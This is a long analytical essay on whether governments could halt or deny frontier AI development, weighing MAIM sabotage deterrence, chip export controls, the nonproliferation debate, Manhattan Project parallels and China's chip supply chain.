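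As a result, governments could make two kinds of mistake. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage the project. In the opposite case, they overlook a new model design and do nothing while China wins. The second mistake could be fatal, so each side would be inclined to strike early and would know that the other was too. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

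Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but blame them on the race itself, which would be just as opaque without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would at least give states a reason to let inspectors in, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. Abecassis had already pointed out that a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it doesn't know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is to begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, so the arrangement would start with the poor visibility that worries Arnold. If every version of the race is this hard to observe, that is a reason to avoid the race, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work in it.

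### The will to attack a nuclear power

An attack on an American data centre might escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be more provocative still. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war this year. Training a model is now a normal business activity, and bombing a data centre would be a drastic response to it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks so harmless, although they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a strike would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself.

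Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments grasp the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the charge from Mazarr's group that sabotage is coercive, arguing that a state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves.

They prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, since in both cases one state attacks another's project before it is complete. This is a closer match than MAD, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mowshowitz offers the counterexample of North Korea, which correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building a bomb.

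Another objection was that a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because a developer has reason to fear sabotage whoever is behind it. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that early, limited attacks would show a rival what it must not do. If engineers blame a ruined training run on faulty chips, their government has received no warning. If the attack is clear enough to serve as a warning, the victim also knows whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja don't explain how a threat of sabotage would remain credible against a counter-threat of nuclear war, and this seems to me the most serious gap in their reply.

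### Preventing the harm or only punishing it

MAD worked by threatening punishment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts that, under the policy of "Assured Destruction", American planners targeted cities and factories, which are much easier to destroy than missile silos. The threat couldn't stop a Soviet attack already under way, but it ensured that the Soviet Union would lose more than it gained by attacking.

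*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this logic into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose I = 1 and D = 100. For a first strike to be worthwhile, the prize has to be worth about 12 if the strike works nine times in ten, and 910 if it works one time in ten. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore deter a first strike. The model has no equivalent of these weapons in the race to advanced AI, because it assumes that the winner dominates everyone else and nobody is left to retaliate. On that assumption, a threat can work only before the project is finished.

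MAIM therefore has to prevent the harm, and Abecassis doubts it can. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the ones it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, sabotage often slowed both countries' projects but never halted them. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

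Mazarr's group also asks why the threat would make anyone stop, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if it carried on and its rival attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are real benefits, but they amount to delay and better information. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that in practice no state would press on against such a response.

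Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39%.

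### Whether to harden data centres or leave them exposed

The balance also depends on both countries staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can keep out well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states. If developers protect themselves better than that, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI*, spying and cyberattacks may stop working. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

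Some of MAIM's critics want that protection anyway. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans might make war less likely, but they would not hold development back.

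Abecassis would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of enough of them for frontier training. Outsiders can observe both, and a strike at that stage is more likely to succeed. But states would then be preventing all advanced AI, including the useful kinds that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to spare.

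## The view that states can only delay or displace AI development

The draft treaty and MAIM both assume that governments could hold back frontier training for as long as they chose. Those who doubt this include politicians afraid of losing to China, the head of a chipmaker that wants to sell there, and computer scientists who think governments should stop trying to limit who has AI. Their arguments can support opposite policies. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, agreed that the United States must win the AI race. Scott wanted the door on chip sales to China "slammed shut", while Huang has argued for years that restricting them helps China.

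### Why a government won't stop alone

A country that stops training AI while its rival continues may soon face a much stronger rival. "Sitting this race out is not an option," Scott said at the hearing, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown in September, but that President Trump rejected it because he sees AI as a contest with China.

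How far this reasoning goes depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. If it would rather lead alone than have both sides stop, it will race whatever its rival does, and only penalties could hold it to a treaty. If it fears superintelligence enough to prefer a joint stop, its problem is trust. Suppose it values a joint stop at 4, leading alone at 3, a race at 2 and stopping alone at 1, and puts the chance that its rival will stop at p:

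- Value of stopping: 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Value of racing: 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

A government should stop if the probability p that its rival will stop is above one half. If stopping alone would be a disaster, with a payoff of −10 instead of 1, p has to be above 92%. Even a frightened government might therefore keep racing until inspectors could tell it with great confidence that its rival had stopped.

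If fear of a rival drives governments, no leading country will accept a binding limit while its competitor is free to train AI models. A country that did so would refute the argument, but a joint, inspected stop would not, because no rival would be continuing. The record so far fits this prediction, but it fits another explanation equally well. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving, and a president who believes that has no reason to stop even if China gives up. Opinion in Washington is also divided. At the same hearing, the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and believed the public was behind her.

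Governments have occasionally given up a weapon while a rival kept it. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly enlarged its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided no inspectors who might have discovered this. Nixon's decision is a real counterexample, but the United States gave up little, because it still had nuclear weapons. Its officials also saw little military use for germs, whereas few officials think the same of AI.

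Competition is a good reason to expect that neither the United States nor China will stop alone, but it doesn't rule out the two stopping together.

### How denial can help a rival

Huang argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that cutting China off from American chips helps Chinese chipmakers improve (Patel, in *Jensen Huang*). In his account, Chinese AI companies still need processors, so they buy them from Huawei and other domestic makers, and the sales pay for better designs. China's programmers, whom Huang counts as half of the world's AI developers, write their software for those chips instead of Nvidia's. Chinese firms can then export complete systems, and the United States loses both the market and the leverage that came with it.

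In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he said that China's semiconductor industry had "doubled, doubled, doubled" after Nvidia's exclusion, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20–30% a year. At those rates an industry a tenth the size of its competitors would catch up in about five years:

(2 ÷ 1.25)^n = 10, so n ≈ 4.9

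But the 20–30% figure covers every kind of chip. AI data centres have grown much faster, and a smaller industry cannot catch up with a larger one if both double every year.

Nvidia would gain a great deal if Huang won this argument, which is a reason to check his claims. He has complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed" to American industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Other people make the same claims. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. He notes that Beijing launched a $47 billion chipmaking fund in May 2024 and has tried to steer companies away from Nvidia.

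Some of this evidence weakens the conclusion. If the Chinese government wants domestic chips anyway, selling it American ones won't change that. The United States allowed sales of the H200, a powerful but not leading Nvidia chip, and in August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects China to build its own industry "one way or another" over many years, and thinks chip sales would only give it a boost in the meantime. Amodei has a commercial interest too, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

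Patel asked Huang how China could do just as well without Nvidia if it wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better. Huang replied that a buyer without a better choice takes the only one available. Both claims about China can be true if Chinese chips are worse now but will improve. In that case, export controls gain time until they do, and Patel thinks the next few years are the critical ones.

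Denial backfires only if it changes what the denied country does. Huang's claim that it backfires would be wrong if Chinese chip production grew no faster under the controls than it would have without them, or if Chinese developers were still badly short of chips after a decade of heavy spending. The controls may well both slow Chinese AI development and speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that November's new American rules will probably slow the development of Chinese models, and that China is pushing harder for self-reliance. Denial can still set a country back by years, even if its rivals end up worse off once that country has its own chip industry.

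The argument is also a weak objection to a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because that treaty would cover Chinese chipmakers too. Huang himself asks for less than open trade. In his written testimony to the Senate (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he accepted that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country.

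### Why AI is hard to keep to a few

A country without good chips of its own can still get capable AI if someone publishes it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model that anyone can use or modify. The release caused enough concern in Washington that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang went there to calm legislators and officials (Washington Examiner, *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China*, 2026).

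In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. These include export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They think such policies are hard to enforce because many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a frontier training run costs little compared with a national budget. As that cost falls, monitoring large data centres becomes less useful.

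Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation is brittle. A government that relies on keeping a dangerous model in few hands has no defence left after a leak or the discovery of a cheaper training method. They would put resilience first, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A government can pay people to find flaws in software, help hospitals and power companies protect themselves, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help no matter who has the model.

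*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that its core techniques are well known, and that a rival state can match the best models within months. This argument gives too little weight to hardware. A government that knows how to train a frontier model still needs tens of thousands of chips to do it. Publishing a model gives everyone its existing abilities but not the means to train a better one, and a better model could not leak if nobody had trained it. The spread of models and techniques is therefore a stronger objection to restricting AI to a few actors than to stopping everyone's development at once.

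Proponents of this view cite encryption software as a historical example. The US government restricted its export, proposed back doors to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption. The example closely matches model weights and algorithms, which people can copy for almost nothing, but it is a poor match for chips.

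But widespread knowledge doesn't always lead to widespread use. Many laboratories can edit genes, yet hardly anyone has used the technique on embryos to produce babies. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Restraint was easy in this case because no government believed it was losing a race.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, publicly available models will stay within months of the best private ones however strict the controls become. A gap of several years would refute them, but they would still object to the controls. They argue that licences and limits on research burden people who have done no harm, that each new technology could give governments a reason to extend them, and that power would collect in a few companies. These are arguments that a stop is undesirable, and their strength depends partly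 on how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, but they concede that nonproliferation looks like an "appealing" and "possibly even a necessary" measure to people who expect superintelligence.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of control can accept that AI will spread eventually and still want to slow it down. Patel's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws. He told Huang that because an American company had the model first, that company could hold it back for a month while other American companies repaired their software. He added that a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a rival can run, which matters because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

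Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They think well-run tests before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. With Rishi Bommasani, they wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that slowing change "can buy valuable time", although they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The remaining dispute is over how long a delay lasts and what people need it for. A few months may be enough to repair known flaws in important software, but that is far too short for Scher and colleagues, who think learning to build superintelligence safely might take decades.

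It can also be misleading to call a decision "inevitable". When Trump said he would not allow regulation to suppress AI, he was stating his intention. Several of the companies that would have to slow down had just said they were willing to do so together.

Governments have acted together to end the use of a profitable technology almost everywhere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. When production of one of the banned chemicals later resumed, scientists detected the new emissions in the atmosphere and traced much of them to eastern China. CFCs were much easier to give up than frontier AI would be, because manufacturers could sell substitutes and no country's military power depended on CFCs. Still, the case is evidence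 against the claim that competing countries never give up a useful technology together.

### Six questions of fact

Whether states could enforce a stop, or would only delay or move development, depends largely on six questions:

1. Are AI chips enough like the materials for an atomic bomb that governments could control them in a similar way?
2. How long would a country cut off from today's chip suppliers need to replace them?
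3. How much have export controls slowed Chinese AI development, and how much have they encouraged China to build its own chips?
4. If one country stops frontier training, how much of the work moves to another?
5. Will better algorithms and decentralised training make forbidden runs too small or too scattered to find?
6. How much AI development could physical attacks on data centres and fabs prevent, and for how long?

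## How far the comparison with the Manhattan Project holds

People who think governments could control AI chips often have the atomic bomb in mind. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and these people hope chips could be a similar point of control. Others cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to argue for developing AI faster. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI with general human-level abilities, as Chessen and Martell (2025) recount in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*.

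The 1940s are a useful test because the United States and Britain tried to keep the atomic bomb from other countries by buying up uranium, attacking a German-held plant and keeping their research secret.

### What the bomb required

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, maps everything a country needed. It had to know that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and that each split frees more neutrons, which can set off a chain reaction. Physicists had published both facts by the spring of 1939. Its government then had to commit a great deal of money, and its engineers had to produce one of two explosive materials:

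- **Uranium-235** makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it (enrichment) takes enormous plants. The American programme used about 10 tonnes of natural uranium per bomb. The bomb itself was fairly simple, and worked by firing one piece of uranium into another.
- **Plutonium** forms when natural uranium sits in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it. The reactor needs a moderator, either graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons down. The Americans used about 500 tonnes of uranium to make plutonium for several bombs. They also had to invent implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once.

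A country that failed at one route to a bomb could try the other. Uranium was the only physical ingredient that both routes needed, so it was the obvious material to restrict.

The American atomic bomb programme cost $1.83 billion from 1939 to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4% of GDP, and the total equalled nine days of American war spending. Oak Ridge, the site of the enrichment plants, took 60% of the money, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford took 20%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak and about 500,000 in total, because many workers soon left. Only 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. Frontier AI is similar in that a few thousand researchers depend on vast industrial facilities.

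The size of the Manhattan Project's uranium enrichment plant was a poor guide to what a later bomb programme would need. Wartime engineers could not get centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, to work. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States succeeded using existing engineering techniques, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

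### Cornering the uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to secure uranium for the project and keep the rest from the Soviet Union. His staff compiled information on deposits in more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mining rights. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), officials moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

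Groves (1945) told the Secretary of War in a secret letter that by December the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output from countries then producing it. But he expected their share to shrink if other countries mined poorer ore. The Trust's countries held 35% of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost were no object, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves saw "no possibility" of complete control, though he thought the Soviet Union could use its own ore only if it completely disregarded the cost.

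Stalin did disregard it. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) reports that the Soviet secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore in the spring of 1945. They were already using prisoners to mine more. In August the Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia, according to the Historical Association the only known source that Groves had not secured by the end of 1943. Deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany added to the supply. By 1948 the programme had enough uranium for industrial-scale work, and it tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

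The Soviet test came long before American intelligence expected it. Analysts had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, although they thought mid-1950 possible (Burr, 2009). They repeated the 1953 estimate three weeks after the test, because nobody had yet told them about the radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected over the Pacific. In 1948 Groves had also told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to come close to matching the Manhattan Project.

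The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb. Mellor finds that a shortage of uranium held the programme back in the first years after the war, and the programme's head, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that uranium captured in Germany had brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But a ruthless government overcame the shortage within four years of Hiroshima. It also needed very little ore, because a few bombs were enough to end the American monopoly. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951.

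### The attacks on heavy water

Heavy water is water whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, which makes it an excellent moderator. German forces captured the world's main source, the Vemork plant, when they invaded Norway in April 1940. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) reports that they raised the plant's capacity from 20 litres to about a ton a year, while German scientists estimated that a reactor would need four to five tons.

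The Allies took more than a year to end heavy water production at Vemork, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017) recounts. In November 1942 British troops set out for the plant in two gliders. Both crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 nine Norwegian commandos climbed a gorge at night, got into the basement and blew up the production cells. The Germans lost about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the plant was running again by May. In November 1943 a raid by 140 American bombers killed 22 Norwegian civilians and barely damaged the equipment, but the Germans expected more raids and gave up production there. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the last of the heavy water to Germany.

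German scientists had proposed a second plant, in Germany, at the end of 1941. The army preferred Norway because it was cheaper, and when work on a German plant began, disputes over prices and patents held it up. The attacks worked as well as they did partly because Germany had left itself with a single supplier.

Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months Germany lost to the raids on its heavy-water supply may have prevented a German victory, while Physics World's *A daring raid* calls the effect "rather limited". The dates support the second view, because Germany had already dropped its bomb project in 1942 and the raids delayed an experimental reactor, not a bomb. The Soviet Union had only two or three kilograms of heavy water in 1943, when Groves was restricting exports, and it used graphite for its first reactor instead.

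### What secrecy achieved

The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, tried to keep it secret once he saw that it could lead to a weapon. In early 1939 he persuaded Enrico Fermi, in New York, not to publish, but could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. The Paris team published its papers in March and April, and by the end of April the German war office had started a secret nuclear project.

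The United States later suppressed the most useful results, including Fermi's finding that graphite could work as a moderator. But Soviet scientists noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Soviet spies supplied the details, which by one Soviet estimate filled 10,000 typewritten pages. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, which may have offset much of the delay the Trust had caused.

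Secrecy worked much better against Germany, whose spies seem to have learned little. Werner Heisenberg, its leading nuclear physicist, was in British captivity when he heard about Hiroshima, and at first he refused to believe that the bomb was nuclear. But the bombing revealed the most valuable secret, that such a bomb could be built, and Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme. AI developers cannot keep this kind of secret, because they sell their models to the public.

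### Why Germany never built a bomb

The German programme failed mainly because its government chose not to pay for a bomb. By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take many years and more industrial capacity than Germany could spare during the war. The government accepted this and abandoned the bomb in 1942, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016). Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him, but nobody disputes that the programme was small. Waltham counts at most 70 scientists, of whom only 40 spent more than half their time on the reactor. One of Heisenberg's large experiments was planned with 3 tons of uranium, while a single Hanford reactor held 255 tons, according to Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores*.

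Poor science contributed to Germany's failure to build a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped start the British programme, thought the Germans overestimated the size of a bomb because they never carefully calculated how much material it needed. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes this judgement and adds that Heisenberg's team was less motivated than the Manhattan Project's scientists.

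Bad management also held back the German project. Heisenberg's last reactor, in a cave in southern Germany, held 664 cubes of uranium and needed about 50% more to work. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) describes records of roughly 400 more cubes that had belonged to a rival German group. Koeth acknowledged in IFLScience's *Were the Nazis Close to Building an A-Bomb?* that the reactor would also have needed more heavy water, so the losses in Norway may have mattered after all. Even with a working test reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb.

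Many writers, including Ord, partly blame a wrong measurement that led German scientists to reject graphite. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that the scientists were right to reject the graphite they had. It contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any sample Fermi considered. The Americans could make purer graphite largely because they had an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Nobody seems to have stopped them in order to block a reactor, but losing them may have hurt the German programme more than some of the deliberate measures did. Waltham reports that the army also refused to pay for trials of further refining.

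Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb is weak evidence that denial works, because the German government doubted the technology and spent little on it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government now has such doubts about AI.

### How the research moved

In March 1940 a French intelligence officer negotiated the loan of Vemork's entire stock of heavy water, 185 kilograms in 26 cans, before Germany could get it. When France fell that summer, the physicist Hans von Halban drove it south, along with a gram of radium. He and his colleague Lew Kowarski took the heavy water to Britain by ship and resumed their experiments in Cambridge, while Joliot-Curie stayed in France. By 1941 Halban and Kowarski could predict that three to six tons of heavy water would sustain a chain reaction.

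Britain could not easily produce that much during the war, and shelved a plan to try. It had already given the Americans its calculations on the bomb, which helped persuade them to commit serious money. In early 1943 the Cambridge team moved to Montreal with its equipment, families and heavy water. The team would have preferred Chicago, where Fermi worked, but the Americans objected that some of its members were citizens of enemy countries and that it had ties to a British chemical company. Relations soured, and the Americans kept the first heavy water from a Canadian plant for their own reactor, which started up in May 1944. The team's first reactor in Canada started up in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. Other scientists from Britain, including Fuchs, went to Los Alamos.

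Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Kowarski returned to France and built its first reactor in 1948, and France tested a bomb in 1960. Moving abroad let the scientists continue their research, but they depended on hosts with their own priorities, and their home countries then had to build the industry themselves. AI researchers could leave just as easily and take a copy of a model with them, but a cluster of 100,000 chips and its power supply would be harder to move.

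### Where chips and uranium differ

The AI column in this table draws on facts about chips, data centres and users from the earlier sections. The last column is a judgement of which technology is easier to deny on each point.

| | Atomic bomb in the 1940s | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Easier to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | Raw material: uranium ore | Manufactured good: AI chips | AI |
| Suppliers | A few rich mines, with poorer ore in many countries | One to three companies for many steps in chipmaking | AI |
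| Visibility | Huge but secret plants; a test spreads radioactive dust | Large data centres are easy to see; small clusters and the abilities of a model are not | Mixed |
| Civilian use | Very little before 1945 | Around a billion users | Bomb |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mixed |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | Anyone with the weights can make copies | Bomb |

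Advanced chips are a better chokepoint than uranium. A government short of rich uranium ore could mine poorer ore at a higher price, but advanced chips have no similar substitute. Uranium can also be stored indefinitely, while a leading chip stays in use at the frontier for about four years, so a country that loses its chip suppliers cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

Uranium and compute also differ in how much a country needs. A country with enough uranium for a few bombs is a nuclear power, even if its rival has a hundred times as much. A larger share of compute, however, keeps being useful. Denying a country nine-tenths of the compute it would otherwise have had puts it about seventeen months behind, at the growth rate given earlier. Export controls can therefore be useful even if they leak far more than the Trust's hold on uranium did.

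Restrictions on AI are more disruptive than the Manhattan Project's control of uranium because AI has more civilian uses. Groves could buy up uranium without hurting any large industry, but the chips used to train AI also run hospital software and chatbots. Chessen and Martell expect general AI to be valuable in countless fields, and think that trying to restrict knowledge of it would fail and slow the United States down. They would rather copy the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian. However, their argument is mainly about knowledge, and they accept that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in compute.

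Private ownership has advantages and drawbacks for a government that wants control. The government can license or tax a company, and a company has to earn money. But the company can lobby against the rules and will want to sell its product to as many people as possible.

### Why copying matters most

By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed design for the implosion bomb, but it took almost four years to test one because it had to mine uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. Each extra bomb was expensive even for the Americans. Their enrichment plants had cost at least $870 million, and at the end of the war the plants could produce enough uranium for one bomb every two months.

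Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. The thief needs chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it, and each further copy costs almost nothing. Ord estimates that even with the security of Los Alamos, a developer's key ideas would leak within two months to two years. The weights are worth more to a thief than the ideas because they require no further research.

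A control regime for AI can tolerate fewer misses than one for nuclear weapons. When inspectors overlook a bomb factory, one country gets a few bombs, and other governments can go on guarding the world's uranium. But if they overlook one training run and someone publishes the weights, every country with enough chips to run the model gains its abilities permanently. A ban on dangerous models therefore has to stop each one before its training ends. Afterwards, chip controls can still limit how many copies people run and whether they can train a better model.

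### What a national AI project would add

Berg and Ho imagine a US project that pools private companies' chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That would be $122 billion or $244 billion a year. Their estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 assumes 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. With 8-bit numbers, each chip does 8 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

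27 × 10^6 chips × 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho checked this against the larger budget. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going on hardware that improves by 30% a year, gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Little of this money would be new, because they already expected American companies to spend roughly that much on the hardware each year. A government would mainly contribute by pooling the chips in one project. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring it forward by about a year.

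The full estimate looks too high given the figures for late 2026. The five largest known data centres, all in the United States, hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents in total. Running together for 100 days at the same speed, they could complete a run of 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate. The data centres have five different owners and are in five different states, so even this smaller run would require new ways of training across long distances.

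Electricity is a bigger problem. Berg and Ho allow 7.4 gigawatts for all 27 million H100-equivalents, but the five sites already need 4.4 gigawatts for their 4.9 million, not counting cooling. At that rate the full project would need about 25 gigawatts. Part of the difference seems to come from Berg and Ho's assumption that a chip working at 40% of its theoretical speed draws only 40% of its full power. With 7.4 gigawatts and today's hardware, a project could run about 8 million H100-equivalents and reach 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is still about 70 times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. More efficient chips would raise that total, and the test runs that developers need before such a large jump would delay the full training run.

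Pooling would also let the president halt the work with one order, instead of having to regulate several companies. The Manhattan Project suggests that a government might be reluctant to give that order. In April 1945 American troops reached Heisenberg's cave and found an unfinished test reactor, which ended the fear of a German bomb that had driven the project. The work continued, with the war against Japan still to win. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

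## How hard the chip supply chain is to replace

A country cut off from AI chips has to build a new industry, because it can't fall back on a poorer substitute the way the Soviet Union did with uranium ore. Some parts of that industry take far longer to build than others. China is the best test case because foreign governments already block its access to several of those parts, and it is spending heavily to replace them.

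The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how long China would need, from late 2026, to replace the foreign suppliers on a commercial scale. American law often applies to suppliers in other countries too, because it covers goods they make with American technology.

| Step | Main suppliers | Their share | Governments with legal power | Time China would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia leads, but others can do it | United States, China | None |
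| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | ASML 98.7%, Nikon 1.3% | Netherlands, Japan, United States | 2 to 12 years |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, Germany, United States | 10 to 18 years |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes nearly all AI chips | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Depends on EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | South Korea, United States | 1 to 4 years |
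| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals | TSMC does most of it for AI chips | Taiwan, United States | A few years |

Chip design is the easiest step to replace, since it takes skilled engineers but no scarce machinery. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and the Beijing company Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers. They have succeeded partly because the US and Chinese governments have restricted what Nvidia can sell there.

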